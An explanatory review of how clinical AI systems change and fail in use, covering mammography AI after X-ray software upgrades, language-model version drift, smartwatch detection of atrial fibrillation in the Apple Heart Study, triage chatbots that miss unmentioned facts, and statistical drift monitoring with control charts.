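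| | September 2023 | January 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement with staff | 87.5% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| Sensitivity | 96.1% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Specificity | 90.8% | 80.8% | 97.5% |

Overall agreement hardly changed between the first and last dates, but the share of true "yes" answers the model missed rose from about 4% to about 8%, while its false "yes" answers fell from about 9% to 2.5%. The last version is worse for a trial that needs to find every death, but better for one that is short of staff to check false reports. The model was sorting trial data, not treating patients, so nobody was harmed, but a clinic that used such a model to decide whom to call back would face the same trade-off without having chosen it.

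Evidence on AI advice to clinicians is more limited. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making*, researchers gave chatbots 12 cases of thyroid nodules or thyroid cancer in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven cases, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some new answers were closer to medical guidelines and others were further from them. Chatbots can answer the same question differently on the same day, so the suppliers' updates may not explain all of these changes.

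*The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* reports a more encouraging result, a rise in the model's score on multiple-choice questions for the UK medical licensing exam from 88.0% in June 2023 to 93.7% in December 2024. But an exam score is an average, and the GPT-4 results from the phone calls show that an average can stay steady while the type of error changes.

Version names also affect how much a clinic can learn from published studies. In *Same Name, Moving Target* (2026), a letter about a review of language models in mental health care, Zhang points out that "GPT-4" covered several releases that behaved differently. A pooled accuracy figure for "GPT-4" may therefore describe a mixture of products that clinics can no longer buy.

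### Locks, notices and retests

The simplest remedy is to keep the version fixed. The Aberdeen programme paused all changes to its X-ray machines while it used Mia live from February to October 2023, because of what the earlier study had found (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*).

Even so, the threshold was probably slightly wrong. Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia before the start, but the programme had no time to do this and get approval. It reused thresholds from the old data, and the AI flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. The difference could be ordinary variation, or the result of another software change on the machines before the pause began. Mia had also moved from version 2 to version 3 in the meantime.

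The error did little harm because humans checked every flag. Radiologists took a second look at the cases of 1,345 women whom Mia had flagged but they had not recalled. They recalled 55 of these women and found 11 more cancers. About nine in ten of the extra reviews took no longer than a normal reading.

An old coding error in a part of the system that the pause did not cover caused a bigger problem. It ended staff members' computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those attending, never reached the AI. Another 1,260 examinations were of kinds that Mia does not accept. Mia read mammograms from about 63% of the women who attended.

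A lock is reasonable for a seven-month study but harder to justify as a permanent policy, because radiologists want the improvements that updates bring. Updates to Hologic machines, for example, have reduced distortions from metal and improved the display of implants. With a hosted language model, the customer can at best ask for a dated version and use it until the supplier withdraws it. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host models, and found that none lets customers verify that the model answering is the one the company evaluated.

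A hospital can avoid that dependence by running an openly available model on its own computers, as *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests. Shi and colleagues did so with a small model they trained on follow-up calls. It reached a sensitivity of 96.3% and a specificity of 96.6% on the same calls they gave GPT-4. The model will stay the same until they change it, but they have to maintain it themselves.

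If versions must change, the people running the AI need to know beforehand, and there are many versions to track. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected settings from 498 mammography machines across the UK and found seven models, each with between two and seven software versions in use. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others 150%. One centre's image processing settings were unique. The audit didn't test any AI on these machines, so it shows how much the images may vary but not how often the variation affects an AI's results.

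Manufacturers usually publish notes about each update, but Mackenzie and colleagues say these are not always complete. The image headers are also hard to interpret, since the part that describes Hologic's processing can contain 145 values, often without a key. Published accounts differ even on the well-studied Aberdeen upgrade. The audit gives version 1.10.0.412 and a fourfold rise in recalls, whereas the original study gives version 1.8 and a threefold rise. Programmes also need notice before installation, because they sometimes can't reverse an update that turns out to worsen the AI's performance.

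Retesting is most practical when the AI changes. Before switching, a programme can run the old and new versions on the same stored mammograms, as the Norwegian researchers did, and look at the cases where the new version did worse. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a system that its developer updated in the ninth and fifteenth months of live monitoring. Tests after each update showed that accuracy had improved.

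Clinics can do the same for language models. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes a separate set of tests for each kind of risk. If a new version breaches an agreed limit, its users review the problem and work out how to reduce it. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* advises hospitals to freeze a version and test again before upgrading, because newer models did better on average but not reliably.

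An upgrade to the X-ray machine is much harder to test in advance, because the programme has no patient images from the new software until after installation. Technicians can X-ray a phantom, an artificial object with breast-like structures, before and after the upgrade. But the machine's software may process a phantom differently from real tissue, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Mackenzie and colleagues see a strong case for training AI on the machine's unprocessed images, which upgrades alter less, but few centres store these, so developers have little to train on.

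### Who has the data to recalibrate?

Local thresholds worked fairly well in Aberdeen and partly in London and St. Gallen. In principle, the AI's maker could let each centre set its own, but De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues warn that many centres would struggle to gather enough data or would lack the expertise to set a threshold properly.

Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes about 150 to 200 cancers found by screening. The Aberdeen programme found 150 a year on five machines. If it upgraded one of them, it would need roughly five years to find enough cancers on that machine alone. The audit found that some software versions are in use for only a year or two, so a version could be replaced before its sensitivity had been measured that precisely.

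Recent upgrades are especially hard to adjust for because confirming that a woman is healthy means waiting three years for her next screening. Kheiron had only 97 cancers to set its post-upgrade threshold in Aberdeen, even after the researchers supplied 35 extra. It also had to count women as healthy without a later clear mammogram to confirm it.

Centres with the same machine and software can pool their cases, which helps with both problems. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues suggest a national framework with representative data for setting thresholds. Such a framework would work better if centres used fewer combinations of machine and software. Blum and colleagues also favour fewer combinations, because radiologists who read images from several machines may misjudge a score of 20 if it is unremarkable on one machine and suspicious on another.

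Developers' own collections may include few studies from some software versions. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a mammography dataset in which one software configuration of the old Lorad Selenia accounts for 45.8% of the studies, while versions 1.7 and 1.8 on the Selenia Dimensions account for 1.8% and 2.5% respectively.

A quicker method is to set the threshold by the share of women flagged, which requires no cancer outcomes. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, one American centre used 114,229 of its past mammograms to find the cutoff score for the top tenth. After an upgrade, a centre could do something similar with far fewer mammograms. If one machine performs 300 examinations in a month, a rise in recall from 11% to 30% means 90 flags instead of 33, which a control chart or an attentive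 radiologist would pick up.

This method works only if the AI's ranking is still good. If the upgrade has made cancers harder for the AI to recognise, the adjusted threshold will produce a normal workload and hide the loss. The adjustment also hides a real rise in cancer, and in London the women screened after it had more cancer than those screened before. A sensible compromise is to correct the recall rate within weeks, have radiologists read everything in the meantime, and check the threshold against cancers as they accumulate.

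Upgrading one machine at a time, as happened in Aberdeen, would also help. The machines still on the old software serve as a comparison. If the AI's scores jump on the upgraded machine, the programme can switch off the AI for that machine while working out a new threshold.

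## Patients as operators: from wearables to chatbots

A screening programme can switch off its AI on one mammography machine because its own staff run the machine. When a patient wears the sensor or types the question at home, no staff member is there to notice a problem. The patient both supplies the data and acts on the result.

Studies reduce this problem partly by choosing their patients. *Increasing adherence and collecting symptom-specific biometric signals in remote monitoring* describes a trial of home monitoring for people with heart failure. Of the 1,695 patients the researchers contacted, 252 were interested. Each had to complete five of seven daily surveys before joining, and 118 took part, 7% of those contacted. A health service that offered the same monitoring to everyone would be dealing mostly with patients like the 93% who did not take part.

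Studies also help the patients they keep. In *Monitoring heart rhythms in adult males with X-linked ichthyosis using wearable technology*, researchers sent each man an Apple Watch, a charger, printed instructions and troubleshooting advice, then emailed regular reminders to send in his readings. Even with encouragement, many people stop. *Step Count, Self-reported Physical Activity, and Predicted 5-Year Risk of Atrial Fibrillation* describes a Framingham Heart Study project in which 1,948 people enrolled and 1,185 used the study watch and returned step counts. The researchers then excluded 244 for wearing it too little, which left fewer than half of those enrolled.

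### The Apple Heart Study, step by step

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that often comes and goes, and it raises the risk of stroke about fivefold. The Apple Watch can detect signs of it by shining light into the wrist to measure the pulse. *Rationale and design of a large-scale, app-based study to identify cardiac arrhythmias* (Turakhia, Desai and colleagues) describes how the Apple Heart Study tested this feature, starting in November 2017. The watch took occasional readings while the wearer's arm was still. If one looked irregular, the software took more, and it notified the wearer once four more readings had confirmed the first.

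The study, funded by Apple, had no clinics. Participants joined through an iPhone app and used their own phones and watches. Anyone who got a notification was supposed to call a study doctor by video. Eligible participants then received an electrocardiogram (ECG) patch by mail, which records the heart's electrical activity, to wear for up to seven days. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) reports the main results, and the *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS collaborative statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (2021) gives the numbers for the steps in between.

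| Step | People | Share of those notified |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 419,297 | – |
| Got a notification | 2,161 | 100% |
| Had the first video visit | 945 | 44% |
| Were sent a patch | 658 | 30% |
| Returned a patch with usable data | 450 | 21% |
| Had atrial fibrillation on the patch | 153 | 7% |

The largest loss of participants came right after the notification. The app sent several reminders, and staff then tried to contact people who had not responded, but 1,216 never had the first visit. That visit was only a video call, so unlike patients in the Thai retinal clinics, they did not have to travel for follow-up.

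People who left the study may still have received care. MedTech Dive reports that 1,376 of the notified people returned a survey after 90 days, and 1,041 of them had contacted a study doctor or another provider. So at least 48% of everyone notified had sought advice, and some of the 785 who did not return the survey may have too.

The protocol told doctors to send anyone with chest pain, breathlessness or fainting to urgent care instead of giving them a patch. This was the safe thing to do, but it removed these patients from the count, and they may have included some of the people most likely to have a serious heart problem.

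The losses also differed by race and ethnicity. In *Racial and Ethnic Representation and Study Engagement*, Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the odds of completing the first visit were about 40% lower for Black and Hispanic participants than for white participants, and 60% lower for Asian participants, after adjusting for other characteristics. If 45% of white participants completed the visit, about 33% of otherwise similar Black participants and 25% of Asian participants would do so. Among participants who completed the visit, patch return rates did not differ significantly between groups. A service that wanted to narrow the gap would therefore do best to start with the first visit.

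### What the predictive value covers

Perez and colleagues report two figures that are easy to confuse. Of the 450 people with usable patch data, 34% had atrial fibrillation at some point while wearing the patch. During the patch week, the watch kept checking their pulses without notifying them. When its readings would have triggered another notification, the patch showed atrial fibrillation at the same time in 84% of cases, which is the positive predictive value.

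The 84% includes only people who returned a usable patch and had another irregular pulse while wearing it. Someone whose first notification came from a one-off misreading would probably not have a second one that week, so that false alarm would be left out. The 34%, by contrast, may be too low, because people put on the patch an average of 13 days after the notification, and a real episode could have ended by then.

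Neither figure applies to the 1,711 people without usable patch data. The share with atrial fibrillation on a patch among everyone notified could be anywhere from 7%, if none of these people would have had it, to 86%, if all of them would have. Using 34% for the whole group assumes that the people who dropped out were like those who stayed. They may have been healthier, if they ignored the notification because they felt fine, or sicker, if they went straight to their own doctor.

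The study also can't show how many cases the watch missed, because only people who were notified received patches. At the end of the study, 404 of the 929 notified people who completed a survey reported a new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. So did 3,070 of the 293,015 who had received no notification, according to MedTech Dive. The watch had alerted only about 12% of the people who reported a new diagnosis. This figure doesn't measure the watch's sensitivity, since people reported their own diagnoses and may have had episodes with the watch off, but it is a good reason not to treat the absence of a notification as an all-clear.

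Participants were young as well, with a mean age of 41. The watch notified 3.2% of those aged 65 or over, compared with 0.16% of those under 40. Too few patches came back to give the precise estimate the researchers had wanted for the older group, and the 97.5% confidence interval for the share with atrial fibrillation ran from 27% to 43%.

### Time off the wrist and unreadable recordings

*Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* measures how often an algorithm had to work without recent data. In this trial, software decided several times a day whether to text 108 heart patients to encourage them to be active. The researchers counted patients as available if their watch had recorded a heart rate in the previous 30 minutes. Over about six months, patients were available at 75.9% of the decision points, leaving about one in four without a recent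 reading. The software sent an average of 0.91 texts a day, but patients were available for only 0.80 of them.

The trial did not measure how much the missing readings worsened the software's choices. The effect is easier to work out for a watch that detects atrial fibrillation. If people wear the watch 76% of the time, and episodes are short and equally likely at any hour, even a perfect algorithm would miss about a quarter of the episodes.

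People can also make a recording that the software can't interpret. Many smartwatches let the wearer take an ECG by touching the watch with a finger. *Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches* describes a study of 734 patients. Excluding recordings that the software could not classify, the Apple Watch's sensitivity for atrial fibrillation was 88% and its specificity 98%. When the researchers counted those recordings as errors, sensitivity fell to 69% and specificity to 81%. These figures imply that the software could not classify the recordings of about 22% of the patients with atrial fibrillation and 17% of the others.

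This is the same problem as an ungradable retinal photograph, except that the patient has to decide whether to try again. Researchers in another study from the same review allowed up to three attempts. A worried person at home might make ten attempts or give up after one.

### Alerts that a phone can silence

A device can also take a correct reading but fail to alert the patient. In a safety notice, the FDA (2025) warned that people using glucose monitors, insulin pumps and other diabetes devices had not received, or had not heard, alerts on their phones. The American Hospital Association (2025) added that some of these cases may have contributed to serious harm, including deaths.

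Ordinary phone use can cause patients to miss alerts. A "do not disturb" setting can block an alert, and the phone may put an app into "deep sleep" if nobody has opened it for a while. Wireless earphones or a car's audio system can change the alert volume. An update to the phone's operating system can change the app's settings, or the app may not support the new version. A patient might switch on a focus mode for a meeting, forget to turn it off, and sleep through a low-glucose alarm that night. Testing the app on a newly configured phone would not reveal this problem.

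The FDA's warning covers connected devices in general, including automated insulin dosing systems, and is not specific to AI. These systems adjust insulin using glucose readings and alert the user when they need to step in. The notice describes missed alerts, not wrong doses. It gives no count of missed alerts, so their frequency cannot be estimated from it. Health Canada has issued a similar warning.

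The FDA advises users to turn off automatic updates, check the manufacturer's website before installing a new version, and test their alerts at least once a month. In a trial, a technician could do all this. But some updates fix security flaws, so a user who delays them leaves the phone exposed. It would be better for the app to check the phone's settings itself and warn the user when alerts can't get through, though no app can detect whether the phone is in another room. The FDA says it is working with manufacturers to ensure they test these settings continuously.

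### Chatbots and the facts that patients leave out

A watch measures its wearer's pulse automatically, whereas a person consulting a chatbot has to decide which facts matter, put them into words, and then pick out the important part of the answer.

The best-known evidence on this is a randomised study from Oxford by Bean and colleagues, with 1,298 members of the public. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study's language models, working alone, identified the right condition in 94.9% of the test scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

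A rough calculation shows how such a large gap could arise. Suppose a user succeeds only by giving the model the deciding facts, getting the right answer, and accepting it. If the model is right 94.9% of the time once it has the facts, the user's two steps must both succeed about 36% of the time (0.345 / 0.949), as they would if each worked 60% of the time. Neither step has to fail most of the time to produce the gap, and a better model would help little unless it also made those steps easier. The comparison shows how much of the models' ability reached their users, but not whether those people would have done better or worse without a chatbot.

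The models in that study are now old. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested newer ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases invented by physicians. In each case, the patient began with a vague message that made the problem sound minor and revealed the danger later. The transcripts show several places where information can get lost.

One patient wrote only about vomiting and possible food poisoning. All three models' replies gave home care advice and a list of warning signs. One reply contained no questions, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, so the vomiting could have been a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. A patient who felt too ill to read to the end, or who thought the first paragraph had answered the question, might never have mentioned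 the diabetes or the missed injection.

In another case, a patient's first message mentioned only a sore leg and a possible pulled muscle. All three models suggested treatment for a muscle strain before asking anything about the risk of a blood clot. The patient mentioned only later that one calf had swollen after a long journey. The models did much better when the opening message was about chest pain, beginning with emergency warning signs and asking questions. Their responses seem to depend on how alarming the first message sounds, but patients with a serious illness don't always sound alarmed.

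In 9 of 12 conversations across the four cases and three models, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. This was not always unsafe, since sipping water does little harm while the model gathers more information. The models corrected 8 of the 9 dangerous plans that patients mentioned, such as going to sleep instead of seeking help. They were much better at responding to dangers that patients mentioned than at finding dangers that patients had not mentioned.

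Other people's opinions can also distort the input. Hua and colleagues cite a test of ChatGPT Health in which the system recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, instead of a visit to an emergency department, for more than half of the emergencies. When the description included family or friends playing down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6.

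It is unclear whether the gap that Bean and colleagues found has narrowed. The July 2026 transcripts suggest that it could still occur with newer models, but they cover only four cases, each run once per model and condition with scripted or simulated patients, so they can't show how often it happens. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of a test affects how often models appear to fail at judging urgency. That study had no human participants either, so it can't show how much of a model's ability carries over when members of the public use it.

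Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, is a more demanding test than an exam because the system had to ask for information instead of receiving it all at the start. But its questions were answered by simulated cases, and real patients may misunderstand a question, leave out an embarrassing fact or close the chat halfway through. A high score in such a test is good evidence that the model can choose the right questions, but almost no evidence about how sick people will answer them.

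### Asking first, and following up

The easiest fix is to tell the model to ask questions before it gives advice. Hua and colleagues repeated their conversations with an instruction to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency, correct unsafe plans, recommend a level of care and give the patient a short summary to read to a clinician. The number of conversations in which the model gave advice before the patient had answered any questions fell from 9 of 12 to none, and the number with a structured summary rose from none to 10.

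The instruction was less effective at getting the model to ask the right question. In the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply. Hua and colleagues also ran the vomiting and leg-pain cases with a simulated patient who answered only what the model asked. They concluded that the instruction did not reliably bring out the deciding facts. A developer could add a fixed question about diabetes, but would then need others on topics such as pregnancy and recent surgery, and a patient in pain may not finish a long list.

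*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tests a tool that takes the structured approach further. The patient states the main complaint and then answers yes-or-no questions. A statistical model estimates the urgency, and a language model words the questions and advice. Patients don't have to guess which facts matter, but they can't easily mention anything the questions don't cover. The tests used a simulated patient, and the researchers screened the 40 conversations for malfunctions before human raters judged them, whereas no one would screen conversations for members of the public.

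Checking the input works best when the software can detect that something is missing. In the toothbrush trial that Trella and colleagues describe, the system stored data that arrived late or in the wrong form but did not learn from them. Omissions are harder for a chatbot to detect, because a message that leaves out the patient's diabetes looks complete. The chatbot could still ask the patient to confirm a short list of the facts it is relying on and the ones it lacks before it recommends staying at home.

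Human follow-up can catch what the software misses, but the Apple Heart Study shows that a reminder and a video call are not enough for many people. In a similar study of Huawei devices, follow-up confirmed 87% of suspected cases, compared with 34% in the Apple study, and almost 80% of high-risk patients received blood thinners, according to the collaborative statement. Doctors in the Huawei study had software to help them decide on treatment. The two studies also differed in their patients and devices, so better follow-up is only one possible explanation for its better results.

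Follow-up also takes a lot of staff time when most alerts are false. In a Michigan study, researchers asked participants to get in touch if a home device reported an irregular heartbeat. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* reports on 86 people who did, mostly because of an alarm on a blood pressure monitor. Five of them, about one in 17, had atrial fibrillation. Eleven could not remember which device had alerted them, so staff sometimes first had to work out what had happened.

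About half a billion smartwatches have pulse sensors, according to *What’s the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*. If they all sent notifications at the rate in the Apple study, about 2.6 million people would receive one within roughly four months. Health services would probably have to give priority to older people and others at high risk of stroke.

A chatbot can make follow-up easier for a patient who already has an appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tests a chatbot that helps people prepare for one. Participants choose what they want help with, chat in their own words, and get a summary with questions to ask. If the chatbot misses something, the clinician may still find it. Someone deciding at night whether to go to hospital has no clinician to do that, so good results from visit preparation would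 not show that a chatbot is safe for that decision.

Only tests with real patients can measure how patients use a chatbot and act on its advice. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tests such a system in a primary care clinic. To be useful to a health service, a trial should count everyone who starts a conversation, including those who leave before the advice appears, and find out where they went for care. Otherwise, like the Apple study, it will provide the most information about people who followed instructions.

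Developers tend to wait until late in their evaluations to study how patients use a product. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, sets out a framework that begins with what users are trying to do, such as checking symptoms. Its three main methods are multiple-choice tests, automated grading by another model, and expert review, none of which requires watching a patient use the product. The framework adds usability testing as a product nears release, and leaves deeper study of whether a particular person can act on an answer to future work. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also expect people to change how they write to a model as they get used to it, so the results of a trial of first-time users may not hold for the same people six months later.

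## Monitoring inputs and outputs

A hospital often has to wait to find out whether an AI system's outputs were correct. The Aberdeen screening programme, for example, can confirm that a woman was healthy only when she returns three years later. In the meantime, staff can monitor whether the system is running, what data it receives, what scores it gives, how many people it flags and how often clinicians override it. These checks don't measure accuracy, but some of the results change within hours of a failure.

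Monitoring clinical AI is a young field. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) observed that machine-learning systems tend to "fail silently" when their inputs change, and compared ways to detect the change. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) searched for methods of monitoring clinical AI and found 39 sources, none from before 2019. Only nine reported that anyone had tested or used the method in a clinic. A clinical informaticist interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". Their medical centre began by checking at least once a year.

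### Checking that the system runs

The simplest checks are counts. If a clinic takes 200 X-rays in a day and gets 140 scores back, 60 X-rays have no score, and staff can find this out without understanding the model. Comparing the two counts daily would have exposed Aberdeen's coding error almost at once. A hospital can also count missing laboratory values and ungradable images, and measure how long each score takes to arrive.

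Daily totals can hide a single bad input. Guan and colleagues distinguish gradual drift from sudden failures, in which one unreadable image or extreme laboratory result leads to a confident but wrong prediction. Software can look for such inputs as each case arrives. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) trained networks to summarise each image as a list of features, then flagged new images whose features were unusually far from the training average. The method caught 98% of CT images taken in the wrong plane and 98% of images that were not chest X-rays, but only 85% of children's chest X-rays mixed in with adults'. A radiographer would notice most of these errors, but may not be checking the images that an automated system receives.

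Checking image headers takes even less effort. In Aberdeen, a program that read the headers as images arrived could have flagged the first image from the upgraded software, before any change in the recall rate was visible. For imaging AI, this check probably gives the most benefit for the effort, although headers don't record some things that matter, such as a dirty lens.

### Comparing two samples

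A drift test compares a recent sample with a reference sample collected while the system was working well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one variable at a time, such as age or the model's score. For each value of the variable, it compares the share of patients at or below that value in the two samples, then takes the largest difference.

Suppose the largest gap is at a score of 20, with 60% of the reference patients at or below it and 52% of the recent ones. With 1,000 patients in each sample, chance alone produces a gap of more than about 6 percentage points only one time in 20, so an 8-point gap is good evidence of drift. With 200 patients in each, the cut-off is about 14 points, so an 8-point gap would not be good evidence of drift.

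An image contains too many numbers to test one by one. Rabanser and colleagues got the best results by passing images through an already trained classifier, which reduces each one to a short list of numbers, and comparing the lists. Many later tests work in a similar way. For example, *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) takes 200 reference images and 200 recent ones and calculates a distance between the two groups. The test then shuffles all 400 images into two random groups 999 times and recalculates the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

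These tests can detect changes that worsen a model's performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. A test on its outputs detected a sudden switch to another manufacturer's X-ray machines, to younger or older patients, and, less clearly, to images from the emergency department. The model's AUC fell with each of these changes.

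Small hospitals may not have enough patients to detect changes in their patient population reliably. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) simulated such changes at a Canadian hospital group. The test detected a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 X-rays in each sample, but never with 500. With the larger samples, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in those aged 65 or over had to reach 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 X-rays, by which time a warning would be of limited use.

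Some systems combine several signals into a single drift score. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a tool called CheXstray does this by comparing header data, the model's predicted probabilities and image features with a reference set. One score is easier to watch than dozens, but staff who get an alarm need the individual signals to find out what changed.

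### Charting the flag rate

A control chart tracks one number over time and triggers an alarm when that number leaves its normal range. Suppose 1,000 women attend a screening programme each week and the AI normally recalls 5% of them. If the cases are independent, the weekly recall rate has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The usual control limits are three standard errors either side of 5%, which here gives 2.9% and 7.1%. If nothing is wrong, the rate crosses these limits about once in 370 weeks.

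A jump to 15%, similar to the one after the mammography upgrade, would be more than 14 standard errors above normal and would show within a week. A programme that checks its figures daily would very probably see it on the first day.

A rise to 6% is harder to catch. It would take about three months, on average, for a weekly rate to cross the upper limit. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is quicker because it adds up small excesses. Zamzmi and colleagues give the formula for upward shifts:

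Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k)

Here xᵢ is this week's rate, μ is the normal rate, and k is an allowance, often half a standard error, that stops ordinary variation from building up. The chart gives an alarm when S passes a limit h, commonly four standard errors. In the example, k is about 0.34 points and h is about 2.8. If the recall rate is exactly 6% every week, S grows by about 0.66 points a week and passes the limit in the fifth week. A second sum tracks falls, which staff are less likely to notice than rises. A smaller k or h catches drift sooner but causes more false alarms.

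The calculation assumes that the mix of women attending is similar from week to week. In the London deployment of Google's system, it varied markedly. Suppose the AI recalls 9% of women attending for the first time and 4% of the others. If 20% are first-timers, the overall rate is 5%. If a mobile unit visits a new district and the share of first-timers rises to 60%, the overall rate rises to 7%, although nothing is wrong with the AI.

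If changes like this raise the weekly standard deviation from 0.7 points to 1.5, a programme that keeps the limits at 2.9% and 7.1% will get a false alarm about one week in six. Limits based on the rate's past variation would be 0.5% and 9.5%. With these, the chart would still catch a jump to 15% immediately, but would usually miss a rise to 7%.

Where radiologists still read every mammogram, it is better to chart the difference between the AI's recall rate and theirs. Both rates rise if the women screened that week are harder to clear, whereas a fault in the AI raises only the AI's rate. This works best if the radiologists decide before they see the AI's result. It would have worked well in Aberdeen, where the upgrade barely affected the human readers.

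Small clinics have the same trouble with charts as with drift tests. If a clinic sees 50 patients a week and the model normally flags 5% of them, the standard error is about 3 percentage points and the chart's upper limit is about 14%. A jump to 15% could easily go unnoticed for a week or two.

### What overrides measure

Both *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* list clinicians' overrides among the things to monitor. Overrides are attractive because they reflect some human judgement about each case and are available immediately.

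Override rates are also hard to interpret. They may rise because the AI has got worse or because clinicians are too busy to read its advice, and fall because the AI has improved or because clinicians have stopped checking it. At Penda Health in Nairobi, clinicians left fewer warnings unresolved after coaching, although the underlying language model was the same. A hospital could learn more by comparing clinicians who use the same system in the same week. If everyone's override rate jumps on one day, the software is the likely cause, whereas a gradual change in one department is more likely to come from the staff.

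### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

Kore and colleagues also studied real drift, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached the hospital group. A test that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the arrival of the disease and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The model's average AUC across 14 findings hardly changed.

A hospital that switched off the model in response to the alarm might have lost a useful tool. But the stable AUC is only partly reassuring, because it covers only the findings the model was built to detect. Kore and colleagues warn that a model may label a new disease as normal. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to test the model again, which is sensible because drift tests cost less than expert labels.

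The opposite case is worse because tests of a model's inputs and scores cannot detect it. A deployed model is normally a fixed formula, so if the mix of inputs stays the same, the mix of scores does too. Concept drift can still make some of the model's answers wrong. Finding these errors requires comparing the model's answers with the correct ones, although a rise in overrides might also reveal them.

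Badea and colleagues tested drift alarms on changes that could not affect a model's results. They used two networks that turn a chest X-ray into 1,024 numbers, called features, which a final layer combines into scores for different diseases. The researchers changed the features only in ways that left the scores the same. In a simpler model whose score is a + b, for example, adding 5 to a and subtracting 5 from b would do this. A drift test on the features gave an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs gave none. The alarms were correct because the features had changed, but no patient would have received a different result.

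They then altered X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. The feature test gave an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. On unaltered images, each test gave false alarms 3% to 7% of the time, so most of the feature test's extra alarms were responses to real changes.

The best signal for predicting the drop in performance depended on the performance measure. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The shift in the model's average probability predicted changes in this score with less than half the error of guessing the average change. For changes in AUC, the shift did worse than guessing, and a test on image features did best. This makes sense because the Brier score depends on the size of the probabilities, while AUC depends only on their order.

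Badea and colleagues used artificial changes, and the two networks had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71 on the new images, below the researchers' preset minimum of 0.75. They repeated the main experiment with two better networks and again found that harmless changes set off only the feature test. When they shifted those networks' outputs directly, the feature test gave no alarms in six trials, even though the larger shifts made the probabilities less accurate. An alarm from the feature test is therefore a reason to look for new equipment or settings, but the lack of one is weak evidence that patients' results are unaffected.

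### Falling confidence as a warning

A model's confidence may be a better guide to harm than its inputs. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested this on a model that detects tumours in microscope images of tissue. Their reference images came from three hospitals with the same type of scanner, and they then tried the unchanged model on images from two hospitals with other scanners.

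Their confidence index is twice the average distance between the predicted probability of a tumour and 0.5. If the model gives two images probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the distances are 0.4 and 0.3, and the index is 0.7. An index near zero means the model is close to guessing. A hospital can calculate the index without expert labels or the original training data, which it rarely has for a commercial product.

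| | Hospital with Hamamatsu scanner | Hospital with Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift, as a multiple of normal variation (one of four measures) | about 130 | about 270 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

By this measure, the larger input shift did not harm the model's performance, but the smaller one severely reduced it. The model's confidence moved in the same direction as its accuracy at both hospitals. This result is promising but comes from only two new hospitals. Guan and Zhou tested 20 batches of images from each, but batches from the same hospital share a scanner, so the 40 batches are not independent tests.

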